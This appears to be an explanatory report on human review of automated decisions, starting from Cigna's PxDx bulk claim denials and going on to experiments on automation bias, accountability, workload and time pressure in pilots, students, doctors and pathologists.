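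Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. Section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to deny a request because the care isn't medically necessary. It sets no minimum reading time, but state regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when they evaluate each case under an employer's plan. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply.

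### What the time figures can show

ProPublica attributes the 1.2-second average to Cigna's documents but doesn't explain the calculation. At that rate, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of doctors' time. The former doctor's estimate of ten seconds for 50 claims works out to 0.2 seconds each. Both figures could be right if the 1.2-second average includes time spent loading each batch, or if other doctors were slower.

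Doctors could have reviewed only a small share of the claims carefully, even if they signed the rest instantly. If the average was 1.2 seconds, they can't have spent 30 seconds or more on more than 4% of the claims, because that 4% alone would have used up all the time (1.2 / 30 = 4%).

The denial counts provide a check that doesn't rely on the disputed average. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases each had handled, and ProPublica published three doctors' totals for January and February 2022, which had 41 weekdays. The table shows how much time each doctor could have spent per claim if they had worked on nothing else for eight hours every weekday.

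| | Denials in two months | Longest possible average per claim | Total time at 1.2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 121,000 | 10 seconds | 40 hours |
| Second doctor | 80,000 | 15 seconds | 27 hours |
| Third doctor | 63,000 | 19 seconds | 21 hours |

Ten seconds may be enough to compare two codes with a policy, but not to read a medical record. This calculation assumes that the scorecard counted denials, as former Cigna doctors told ProPublica. Cigna didn't respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

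### Cigna's defence

Cigna describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. It says the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as vitamin D screening, chemical peels and dermabrasion, and automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. The denials make up less than 1% of all claims Cigna receives. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, the software would have approved about 4.7 million claims in the same two months.

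The company also argues that the denials do little harm because patients have already had the treatment. It says a doctor who used the wrong code can correct it and resubmit the bill, and doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill patients for denied claims. Cigna says the savings go to the employers and other organisations whose plans it runs, and that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Its lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and say doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies based on published research.

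In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but a fixed rule for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. Cigna says PxDx involves no artificial intelligence or machine learning, which fits ProPublica's description of the system.

Cigna compares PxDx with the routine payment checks of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Medicare also denies bills that lack an acceptable diagnosis code. Cigna says its process gives doctors more protection because a medical director reviews the mismatches and will discuss them. ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded bills but doesn't deny payment on medical grounds.

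Rejecting a bill because of a missing code is clerical work that software can do alone. But Cigna told patients that their care wasn't medically necessary, which is a clinical judgement. If a doctor's signature is supposed to represent that judgement, the doctor needs enough information to make it.

### Whether a careful review would have changed the result

The time records can't show how many of the denials were wrong. Software that only compares codes is unlikely to misread them, so the likelier errors are that the treating doctor entered the wrong code or that the patient had the test for a good reason that Cigna's list didn't cover. A medical director who saw only the codes might have missed either error even after ten minutes of review.

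Careful reviewers can also disagree. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then reviewed his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* argues that this was a poor example, though it says there is little doubt that Cigna and other insurers deny claims they should pay. Cigna cites research by the American Board of Internal Medicine that vitamin D tests don't improve treatment unless the patient has a specific diagnosis.

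Appeals wouldn't settle the matter either, since Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Figures for other insurers show how uncertain the share of wrong denials can be. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval of care under private Medicare plans, and insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials appealed. That is roughly 10% of all denials. The share that were wrong could therefore range from about 10%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 98%, if every one was mistaken. Even this range assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake by the first reviewer.

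### The lawsuits and the regulators

Several Cigna members sued in California in July 2023. The main ruling so far is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. In ruling on such a motion, a judge usually assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law.

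The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna broke a promise in their plans that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its medical directors made those decisions by using PxDx to issue the denials. Judge Dale Drozd ruled that the plan's wording didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also ruled that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a violation of section 1367.01(e), since doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not oversee the algorithm.

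These rulings interpret the plans and the law, and do not establish that Cigna's doctors behaved as the plaintiffs allege. The court examined evidence on one factual question and agreed with Cigna that three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, had not had their claims denied through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial and that there were no such letters for these three, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to payment.

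By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million members, Hoff reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Under the schedule the two sides proposed in August, written arguments on that request would continue until March 2027. A similar case in Connecticut, tracked in Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023), was also still active in August.

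State insurance commissioners and federal lawmakers raised concerns soon after ProPublica's original article, according to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* in Becker's Payer Issues. A congressional committee asked Cigna for its internal memos on whether PxDx was legal, and two organisations that accredit health insurers opened investigations. These inquiries are not findings that Cigna did anything wrong.

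### A process that depended on fast signatures

The published accounts suggest that the doctors signed so quickly because Cigna designed the process so that they wouldn't need to read. They may instead have trusted the software too much, but the design of the process is a simpler explanation.

Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a medical director then reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had therefore spent less by paying for cheap tests than by denying them. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed PxDx, said PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". He said that requiring doctors to review each denial individually would have meant hiring many more of them.

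A company presentation from 2014 shows why speed mattered. Cigna was considering whether to add a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. At the time it paid for the test in every case without review. Officials estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or

$2,400,000 / 17,800 ≈ $135 per denied claim.

An ordinary review costing a few hundred dollars would have eliminated that saving, so the change saved money only if doctors spent very little time on each signature.

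Cigna had been paying for this test without review, and it then began denying some claims with what former employees describe as no real review. There was no earlier period of careful reading for the software to erode, so the PxDx case is weak evidence that doctors gradually relax as they get used to software. It is better evidence that an organisation can obtain a professional's signature without giving that person the means to check.

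The volume also made careful reading impractical. At two minutes per claim, the busiest doctor would have needed about two years of full-time work to review two months of denials. The monthly scorecards showed how fast each doctor cleared cases. A former official told ProPublica that some executives questioned whether such fast denials were lawful, but the legal department approved the idea.

If former employees described the process accurately, the doctors rubber-stamped the denials, but that doesn't show what they thought of the software. Much of the account comes from anonymous sources, and the three doctors whose totals were published didn't respond to ProPublica. Some doctors may have believed that Cigna's coverage policies had already settled the medical question. An experiment could test this by giving such doctors the patient files and enough time. Those held back by the process would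 start to read the files and overturn some denials, while those who trusted the list would probably keep signing.

A company can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an algorithm without rushing them. UnitedHealth and Humana face lawsuits over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing them with about six million others. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. A reviewer with such a target could read the whole file, conclude that the tool was wrong, and follow it anyway.

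## Pilots and students held accountable for checking automation

According to former employees, Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, although each signature was supposed to represent a doctor's own judgement. Rules that require a professional's signature rest on the idea that people who must answer for work will check it. Written out as an argument, the idea has four premises:

- The signer knows that someone will judge her on whether the work is right.
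- She is able to detect an error in it.
- She has enough time to look.
- She expects to answer for an error if she misses it.

The argument is that she will check before she signs if all four are true. Psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA in the 1990s, tested parts of this argument in experiments with students and airline technology. Their experiments are much older than language models but remain some of the most direct tests of whether accountability makes people check a machine.

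### Students with an imperfect monitoring aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a simulated flight task for students. Each student had to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target with a joystick while also pressing a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned the students that the aid could be wrong, but said the map and gauges were always accurate.

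An *omission error* is a failure to notice a problem because the automation didn't flag it. A physician who sends an AI-drafted reply that overlooks a child's ketoacidosis makes a similar error. A *commission error* is following a wrong automated instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Passing on a draft's outdated vaccination advice is similar.

In the first experiment, 80 students each handled 100 events. Half the students had the aid and half did not. The aid was right about 88 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The table shows the average number of events that students handled correctly. For the six that the aid failed to announce, any response counted as correct. The figure of 6 for students without the aid follows from the other averages.

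| | Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6 (no wrong instruction to follow) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They followed 65% of its wrong instructions. The aid still improved their overall score because it was usually right. But a student who always obeyed it would have scored 88, so the students' checking added less than one point. They responded correctly to between five and six of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but made errors on about five of the events it handled correctly, perhaps through slips.

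Students in the comparison group, who had no aid, noticed nearly all the events that the aided students missed, which shows that students were able to detect them. The experiment with AI-drafted patient messages lacked this kind of evidence.

Overconfidence in the aid doesn't seem to explain the errors either. The aid was 94% reliable at announcing events, but students who used it estimated its reliability at about 81% on average. In Lijo's model of worthwhile checking, people who underestimate a system would check it too much. These students checked too little, at least given that the correct answer was always on the screen. But they had no obvious reward for extra effort, and they also had to steer an aircraft.

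Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This fits Cummings's concern, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, that computers in military systems may weaken their users' sense of moral responsibility. But the students answered the question after the task, and having followed the aid might well have led them to describe it as responsible.

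### What people had to answer for

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then varied what students would have to justify. Some were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their responses, others for something narrower, such as how fast they responded or how well they steered. A comparison group was not accountable at all. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but accountability for speed or steering didn't have the same benefit.

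Because the researchers assigned who was accountable for what, the experiment is good evidence that accountability can reduce errors. It also tested the effect of knowing what one will be judged on. An organisation may tell a reviewer that she answers for the accuracy of every draft, then discuss only the length of her queue at her monthly meeting. In practice she is then accountable for speed, and the experiment gives little reason to expect that kind of accountability to improve her checking. Cigna's monthly scorecards, which counted the cases each doctor had handled, could have had the same weakness.

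Requiring people to check may also achieve little. In a second experiment in the NASA report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. They told a third group to verify and also taught them about omission and commission errors. On average, the three groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions. Only the third group showed a significant improvement, and it still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. None of the three approaches significantly reduced omission errors.

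The students who were required to check the automation knew about the requirement, but they apparently didn't expect anyone to ask whether they had followed it. That may be why the rule had so little effect, though the experiment didn't compare a rule alone with a rule plus an interview.

The pairs made about as many errors as students working alone, even though the researchers had told both members that they were responsible for monitoring. This may be because people often put in less effort when they share a task. A simpler possible explanation is that the "co-pilot" also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Having a second person sign off on an AI draft could fail to reduce errors for either reason.

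Kupfer et al. (2023) found a similar difference between telling people about a system's errors and telling them they are responsible. In the experiment, people selected job applicants with the help of an AI-based system. Before they started, some read about the system's possible errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and some received only general information. Those who had read about errors checked more of the underlying material, but those who had read about their responsibility did not, which the researchers hadn't expected.

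This null result is a closer match to a signature line than the student experiments are, because people who sign also read a statement that they are responsible. Reading that you are responsible is different from expecting an interview about your decision, so the result doesn't show that real consequences would have had no effect.

### Professional pilots

Students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody for their performance, so being told they will have to justify it changes their situation far more than it would for professionals, who are already accountable. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported an experiment in which pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which display flight information on computer screens, flew simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant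 effect.

They then looked at how accountable the pilots said they felt. Pilots who reported feeling strongly accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other information, and made fewer errors.

Pilots who felt more accountable checked more, but the data don't establish that feeling accountable made them check. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, without either causing the other. Pilots may also report having felt accountable because they remember checking the instruments. And the researchers ran this analysis after the planned comparison had failed to show an effect, which raises the risk that the pattern is due to chance.

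*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an early summary of parallel studies of students and pilots, is easy to misread because it states both results in terms of perceived accountability. A reader could take "accountable pilots" to mean pilots whom the researchers had made accountable, and so credit the experiment on pilots with an effect it didn't find.

The experiment was small, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The pilots may also have felt accountable regardless of what the researchers told them, since airlines regularly assess their pilots in simulators and a bad result can keep a pilot from flying. If so, both groups felt accountable, and the experiment tested only the effect of slightly more accountability.

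If that explanation is right, reminding professionals of their duties may not improve their review. A doctor or engineer who signs AI drafts is more like the pilots than the students, because she could already lose her licence. The pilots' results are therefore a better guide to what happens when an organisation adds to existing accountability than the students' results, which suggest what might happen if it gave accountability to people who had none.

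### Whether anyone will ask

Someone who signs a draft is formally responsible for it, but she may have good reason to think that nobody will trace an error back to her. Lijo's model can show how much this matters. In his main example, a missed error wastes 600 minutes, repairing one takes 10, and finding one takes 5 on average. If 10% of drafts contain an error, it is best to spend 12.3 minutes checking each draft.

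Now suppose that the reviewer bears the 600-minute loss only when someone traces the error to her, and that she considers only her own costs. If that happens half the time, she expects to lose 300 minutes per missed error, and her best choice is to check for about 9 minutes. If it happens one time in ten, she expects to lose 60 minutes. By Lijo's threshold formula, checking is then worthwhile for her only if the draft error rate is above

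5 / (60 − 10) = 10%,

so she has no reason to check at all. Her signature is the same in each case. Most professionals care about more than their own costs, of course, and a rare penalty can be severe enough to make up for its rarity.

Few experiments have tested this premise with automation. Wilkins (2019) points out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that the researcher in earlier studies was present as an authority figure, which might itself have made people more compliant. Most reviewers at work don't have someone in authority watching them.

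Wilkins had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner while nobody in authority was present. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he wasn't collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared, in their own scores and in their partner's scores, but not in the combined score. Expecting an interview therefore changed how people behaved without clearly making the team more successful.

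The contrast between the groups is also stronger than most workplaces could produce, because one group believed their actions would not be recorded. With 11 outcomes and only 20 people per group, one or two of the differences could be due to chance.

The groups also didn't differ significantly in how prepared people felt to justify their decisions. Among the pilots, what people said about accountability was associated with their behaviour, while the researchers' instructions made no significant difference. In this game, the instructions were associated with a difference in behaviour but not in what people said. The questions differed between the two studies, but the contrast is another reason to be wary of measuring accountability by asking people how accountable they feel.

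*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging result. In the experiment, 52 students tried to identify friends and enemies in simulated combat with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the better one, but only when they weren't held accountable. Accountable students may have caught more of the weaker aid's mistakes, but the result could also mean that they made worse use of the better aid. Each combination of aid and accountability had only about 13 students.

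The management consultants misled by GPT-4 also expected somebody to look at their work. They might have done even worse otherwise, but that expectation didn't guarantee that they would catch the model's mistake.

### Other ways to cope with being judged

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Someone who expects to be judged wants to be judged favorably, and checking the work is only one way to achieve that.

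Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested three ways people respond when they have to justify their views. People who know what their audience thinks, and haven't committed to a position, tend to adopt the audience's view, which takes little effort. People who don't know what the audience thinks are more likely to consider several sides and look for flaws in their own position. People who have already committed to a position put their effort into defending it.

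Only the second response resembles careful review. A reviewer whose manager has publicly celebrated the new AI system knows what the manager wants to hear, so being accountable to that manager may make her approve more drafts. A reviewer who has already signed 300 similar drafts has those approvals to defend, and if an auditor asks her to recheck them, she may mostly look for reasons why they were fine.

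A researcher who studies accountability told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The researcher said it helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to justify what they have said or done before. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock that reached a similar conclusion and added that people should know they are accountable before they decide. He objects that people at work usually know their audience, such as a manager or voters.

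The objection is fair, but an organisation could keep some of the uncertainty. A reviewer might know that a respected colleague will question her about a few drafts each month, but not which drafts or what the colleague thinks of the AI system. These studies make that arrangement look promising, though they didn't test it on people reviewing AI drafts.

Accountability can also push people towards whichever choice is easiest to defend. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue that managers who must answer to a third party may anticipate what that party will prefer, and sometimes make worse decisions as a result. They compare decisions about running a business with decisions about what to report to others. Suppose a manager believes that an auditor trusts algorithms. If she follows the algorithm's estimate and it proves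 wrong, she can say that anyone would have done the same, but if she overrules it and is wrong, she has to defend her own judgement.

With a different audience, the same concern could lead reviewers to correct too much. A doctor who expects blame for every AI error she lets through, but none for the good advice she discards, has reason to rewrite anything she is unsure about. The recruiters overruled about 15% of a perfect AI's recommendations even though nobody would later blame them for a bad hire. If they had faced blame only for following the AI's mistakes, they might have rejected even more correct recommendations. An organisation that counts only missed errors would record this overcorrection as an improvement.

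### Time to look

These experiments provide the least evidence on the premise about time, because none of them gave one group longer to check than another. Students in the NASA simulation had to steer continuously, and a gauge that entered its red zone returned to a safe value after ten seconds if they didn't respond. Accountability for accuracy helped under those conditions, so people could evidently find some spare attention when they had a reason to.

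But attention is limited. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, concludes that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the others compete with the automated one for their attention. A reviewer with a hundred drafts and an hour to read them can give each one only 36 seconds, even if she knows exactly what she will be held accountable for and fully expects to be.

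## Telling automation bias apart from workload and time pressure

Suppose an audit finds that a company's reviewers miss 70% of the errors in its AI drafts. The reviewers may trust the machine too much, have too little time, or be tired by the time they reach the faulty drafts. The errors may be hard to find even for someone who looks carefully. The reviewers may also be *anchoring*, which means that a draft pulls their judgement towards what it already says, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

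These explanations all predict a high miss rate, so the 70% can't show which is right. Their causes also tend to occur together. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. A doctor using a reliable system late in a busy shift meets all three conditions.

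### Crossing the source with the load

Researchers can separate trust in the machine from workload by giving reviewers drafts with planted errors. They tell a random half of the reviewers that an AI wrote the drafts and the other half that a colleague did. Within each half, they randomly assign some reviewers ten drafts to clear in an afternoon and others the same ten plus thirty more. The extra drafts need planted errors at the same rate, because otherwise errors would be rarer in the larger pile and the low-prevalence effect could explain the result. The researchers then compare miss rates on the ten drafts that everyone saw. The figures below are invented.

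| Stated source | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 30% missed | 50% missed |
| AI | 40% missed | 70% missed |

The miss rate rises by 40 points between the top left and bottom right of the table. Changing only the source adds 10 points (from 30% to 40%), and changing only the load adds 20 (from 30% to 50%). If the two effects simply added up, reviewers with a heavy load of AI drafts would miss 60%. They miss 70%, so the last 10 points come from the combination:

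70 − 30 = 10 (source) + 20 (load) + 10 (combination).

Reviewers who run short of time might, for example, save it mostly on the drafts they believe a machine wrote.

The split depends on the starting point. An office that already has a heavy load of AI drafts could cut its miss rate by 30 points by lightening the load, or by 20 points by having colleagues write the drafts. These add up to 50 points, more than the whole rise, because each includes the 10 points that come from the combination. The extra effect of the combination also looks smaller in proportional terms, since the AI label raises misses by a third under a light load and by two-fifths under a heavy one.

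An experiment like this would need about 700 reviewers in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point combination, if each reviewer judged one faulty draft. The simulation with AI-drafted patient messages had 20 physicians.

The design also needs to account for fatigue. If researchers shuffle the order of the drafts, they can check whether reviewers miss more of the errors that come late in the pile. A tired reviewer should miss more of those even with plenty of time left.

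### Why some people should work without a draft

Everyone in the four groups reads a draft, so the design, like the simulation with patient messages, still needs a group that does the same work from scratch. If 10% of that group made the planted mistake themselves, having a draft would account for 20 of the 30 percentage points in the easiest group, and if 30% did, it would account for none of them. Hiding the AI suggestions in the Spanish consultations served the same purpose.

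A tutoring experiment, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), included a group that saw no AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong and showed only its answer, tutors followed it in 66% of cases and people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, in about 76%. Participants without suggestions made such mistakes significantly less often. The wrong suggestions therefore caused mistakes, but they all came from an AI, and a colleague's might have caused just as many.

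### Several tasks at once

The idea that complacency requires competing tasks comes largely from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In the study, 40 people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

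After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the other group at noticing its failures. Workload or tiredness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had done the same tasks for the same time. But when monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. Heavy load therefore seems to have been necessary for complacency but not sufficient, like the combination effect in the invented example. The poor performance also resulted from reliability being constant, not specifically from it being high, so people may have relaxed because the system seemed predictable, whether or not it seemed good.

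Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six from health care, and rated how complicated it was to verify the automation's output in each task. They found automation bias even when people had only one task, which challenged the view that it requires several. These cases typically involved making a diagnosis when the output was hard to verify. Checking a diagnosis means repeating part of the diagnostic work, whereas someone can see whether a monitoring system has missed something by glancing at a gauge.

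Checking most AI drafts is more like checking a diagnosis than reading a gauge, so removing reviewers' other tasks might not be enough to make them check well. The review is limited, however, because it compares separate studies whose tasks differed in many ways, and few of those studies tested whether people made significantly more errors with automation than without it.

### Prescribing with a wrong alert

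Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, varied the quality of a software aid and the amount of work. They asked 120 medical students near the end of their degrees to prescribe medicines for nine fictitious patients. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software warned about the dangerous medicine. For another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. For the remaining three, it was switched off, and the students knew this. The students could always look up medicines in a built-in reference.

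The short cases had three medicines and the long ones had eight, along with more details about the patient. In a third version, the software interrupted a short case with a dose calculation. The table shows how often students prescribed the dangerous medicine.

| | No aid | Correct aid | Wrong aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short case | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Short case with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
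| Long case | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |

The wrong aid made students miss many more errors, but the extra work made almost no difference. Compared with no aid, the wrong aid raised the share of errors missed by 33 percentage points in short cases and 27 in long ones, so a heavier load didn't make students more vulnerable to it. Interruptions had no significant effect either. The comparison with no aid is essential because students missed nearly half of the errors even without an aid, so the wrong aid accounted for less than half of the misses.

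One reason for caution is that students had more to do in the longer cases but could also take more time over them. They spent a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds on a long case and 2 minutes 45 seconds on a short one. Lyell and colleagues also suspect that the long and short cases didn't differ enough in difficulty, because students without an aid made about as many errors in both.

The false warnings may also have contributed to the missed errors. Each list had exactly one dangerous medicine, so a student who had removed the safe medicine after a false warning may have thought the problem was solved. No student received a warning from a human pharmacist, so the harm may come from wrong warnings in general, whether or not they are automated.

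*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) used computer logs from the same experiment to examine how students checked. In cases where they opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when they had no aid, 27% with the wrong aid and 18% with the correct one. They also spent a smaller share of their time on it in long cases (20%) than in short ones (34%). Given the median times, this is very roughly 18 seconds of reading per medicine in short cases and 8 seconds in long ones.

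The total reading time was thus about a minute in both long and short cases, so the students checked each item less when there were more of them. But they opened the reference for the dangerous medicine about as often in long cases as in short ones, which may be why they didn't miss more errors. They may have concentrated on the medicines that looked suspicious.

Among students without an aid, 35% opened the right page and still made the mistake, compared with 46% of those with the wrong aid. More time might have helped those who read too quickly, but others may not have understood what they read.

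*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* reports that, in an earlier analysis of the experiment, students who missed errors experienced less mental load than those who didn't. If overload had caused the misses, we would expect the opposite. However, checking takes mental effort, so careful students would have had a heavier load anyway.

### Working against the clock

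A time limit is different from extra work, and Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested one directly in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images after a two-week break with estimates from a real AI system. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

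The experts' estimates were more accurate overall with the AI. Without it, they were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points with no time limit and 15.3 with the countdown. With the AI, the averages were 11.7 and 12.2, so the countdown increased the error by less.

Rosbach and colleagues counted a decision as automation bias if the expert was first on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, and then joined the AI on the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including the many for which the AI was on the correct side, so it is not a miss rate.

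The average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure seems to make the bias more severe. But each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

There is stronger evidence that experts moved closer to the AI's estimate under time pressure. On the researchers' scale, 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate. An expert who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average was 0.48 without a countdown and 0.54 with one (p = 0.017).

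That shift toward the AI's estimates may have been sensible, because the countdown made the experts' own estimates worse but couldn't affect the AI's. Even a score near 0.5 isn't in itself a sign of bias, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually improves accuracy. The experts erred by giving weight to the AI when it was wrong, but they couldn't tell for certain when it was.

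The experiment also can't show that the AI caused all 38 reversals. Experts often disagree when they estimate tumour cells, and the same expert might well give a different answer two weeks later. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how often experts change their answers anyway. A second group, given estimates from a fellow pathologist, would have shown whether the experts were anchoring on the AI or on any number they saw. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists usually feel rushed because they have many cases, whereas the experiment used a countdown.

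Other studies of time pressure have had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they depended on it less. In a third study, time limits made people adjust less from an AI's prediction of how students would perform, but a study of anchoring on consumer prices found no effect of time pressure. One possible reason is that consulting an aid sometimes takes time. A hurried person may skip advice that she has to request but accept advice that is already on the screen.

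A much larger set of experiments suggests that people follow wrong advice with or without time pressure. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer, and an AI assistant they could consult. Hidden instructions determined whether the assistant was right or wrong. Across three experiments, the 1,372 participants consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, compared with having no assistant, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the AI was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

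The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added feedback and a payment for each puzzle. Both changes affected how well people did on their own, but a faulty AI still made them less accurate. Reviewers who have more time may therefore do better overall and still follow bad advice. Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more followed it more readily. This suggests that trust contributes to the effect, although trusting people may differ from others in ways that also affect their answers.

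### Difficult work and awkward corrections

Two sets of experiments come close to the crossed design, but they varied the difficulty of the work rather than the amount. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three online experiments in which people received advice from an algorithm or a crowd of their peers. As the task became harder, people relied more on the algorithm relative to the crowd, which is a combination effect of source and difficulty.

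However, Bogert and colleagues also found that people discounted inaccurate advice more strongly when they thought it came from an algorithm. People can therefore rely more on algorithms in general and still catch more of their errors. Advice from a crowd also differs from a draft by one colleague, because people may expect a crowd to be right more often.

The code review experiment by Singh and colleagues is closer to sign-off. It varied both the AI label and the complexity of the code, but detected an effect only of complexity. Developers can often test their doubts about code by reasoning through it, which may make its source matter less.

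Reviewers may also find an error and leave it in because fixing it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected less. The evidence on effort is stronger because the researchers could control the effort required but not people's existing attitudes to AI. A physician who has to rewrite half of a reply to fix one omission has the same reason to leave it in, even if she distrusts the AI and has time to spare.

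### What each case can identify

The table classifies the main cases by how well they separate these causes. "Varied" refers to what the researchers deliberately changed, unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Held constant | Varied | Cause it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, patient messages | Messages, drafts and errors | Nothing between physicians | None |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Stated source | Whether the suggestion was right | None, without readings made without AI |
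| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants | Business case and evidence | Access to GPT-4 and training | Effect of using GPT-4, but not the reason for it |
| Goulas and colleagues, teachers | Student's answers, wrong mark and workload | AI or colleague as stated source | The AI label |
| Singh and colleagues, developers | Decision to accept or reject | Stated source, complexity and correctness | The AI label and difficulty |
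| Dell'Acqua, recruiters | Type of task and pay | Accuracy and description of the AI | Effect of an apparently better AI |
| Lyell and colleagues, prescribing | Software and drug reference | Aid, length of case and interruptions | Harm from a wrong aid, and the amount of work |
| Rosbach and colleagues, pathology | Images | AI estimates and countdown | Effect of a time limit on following the AI |
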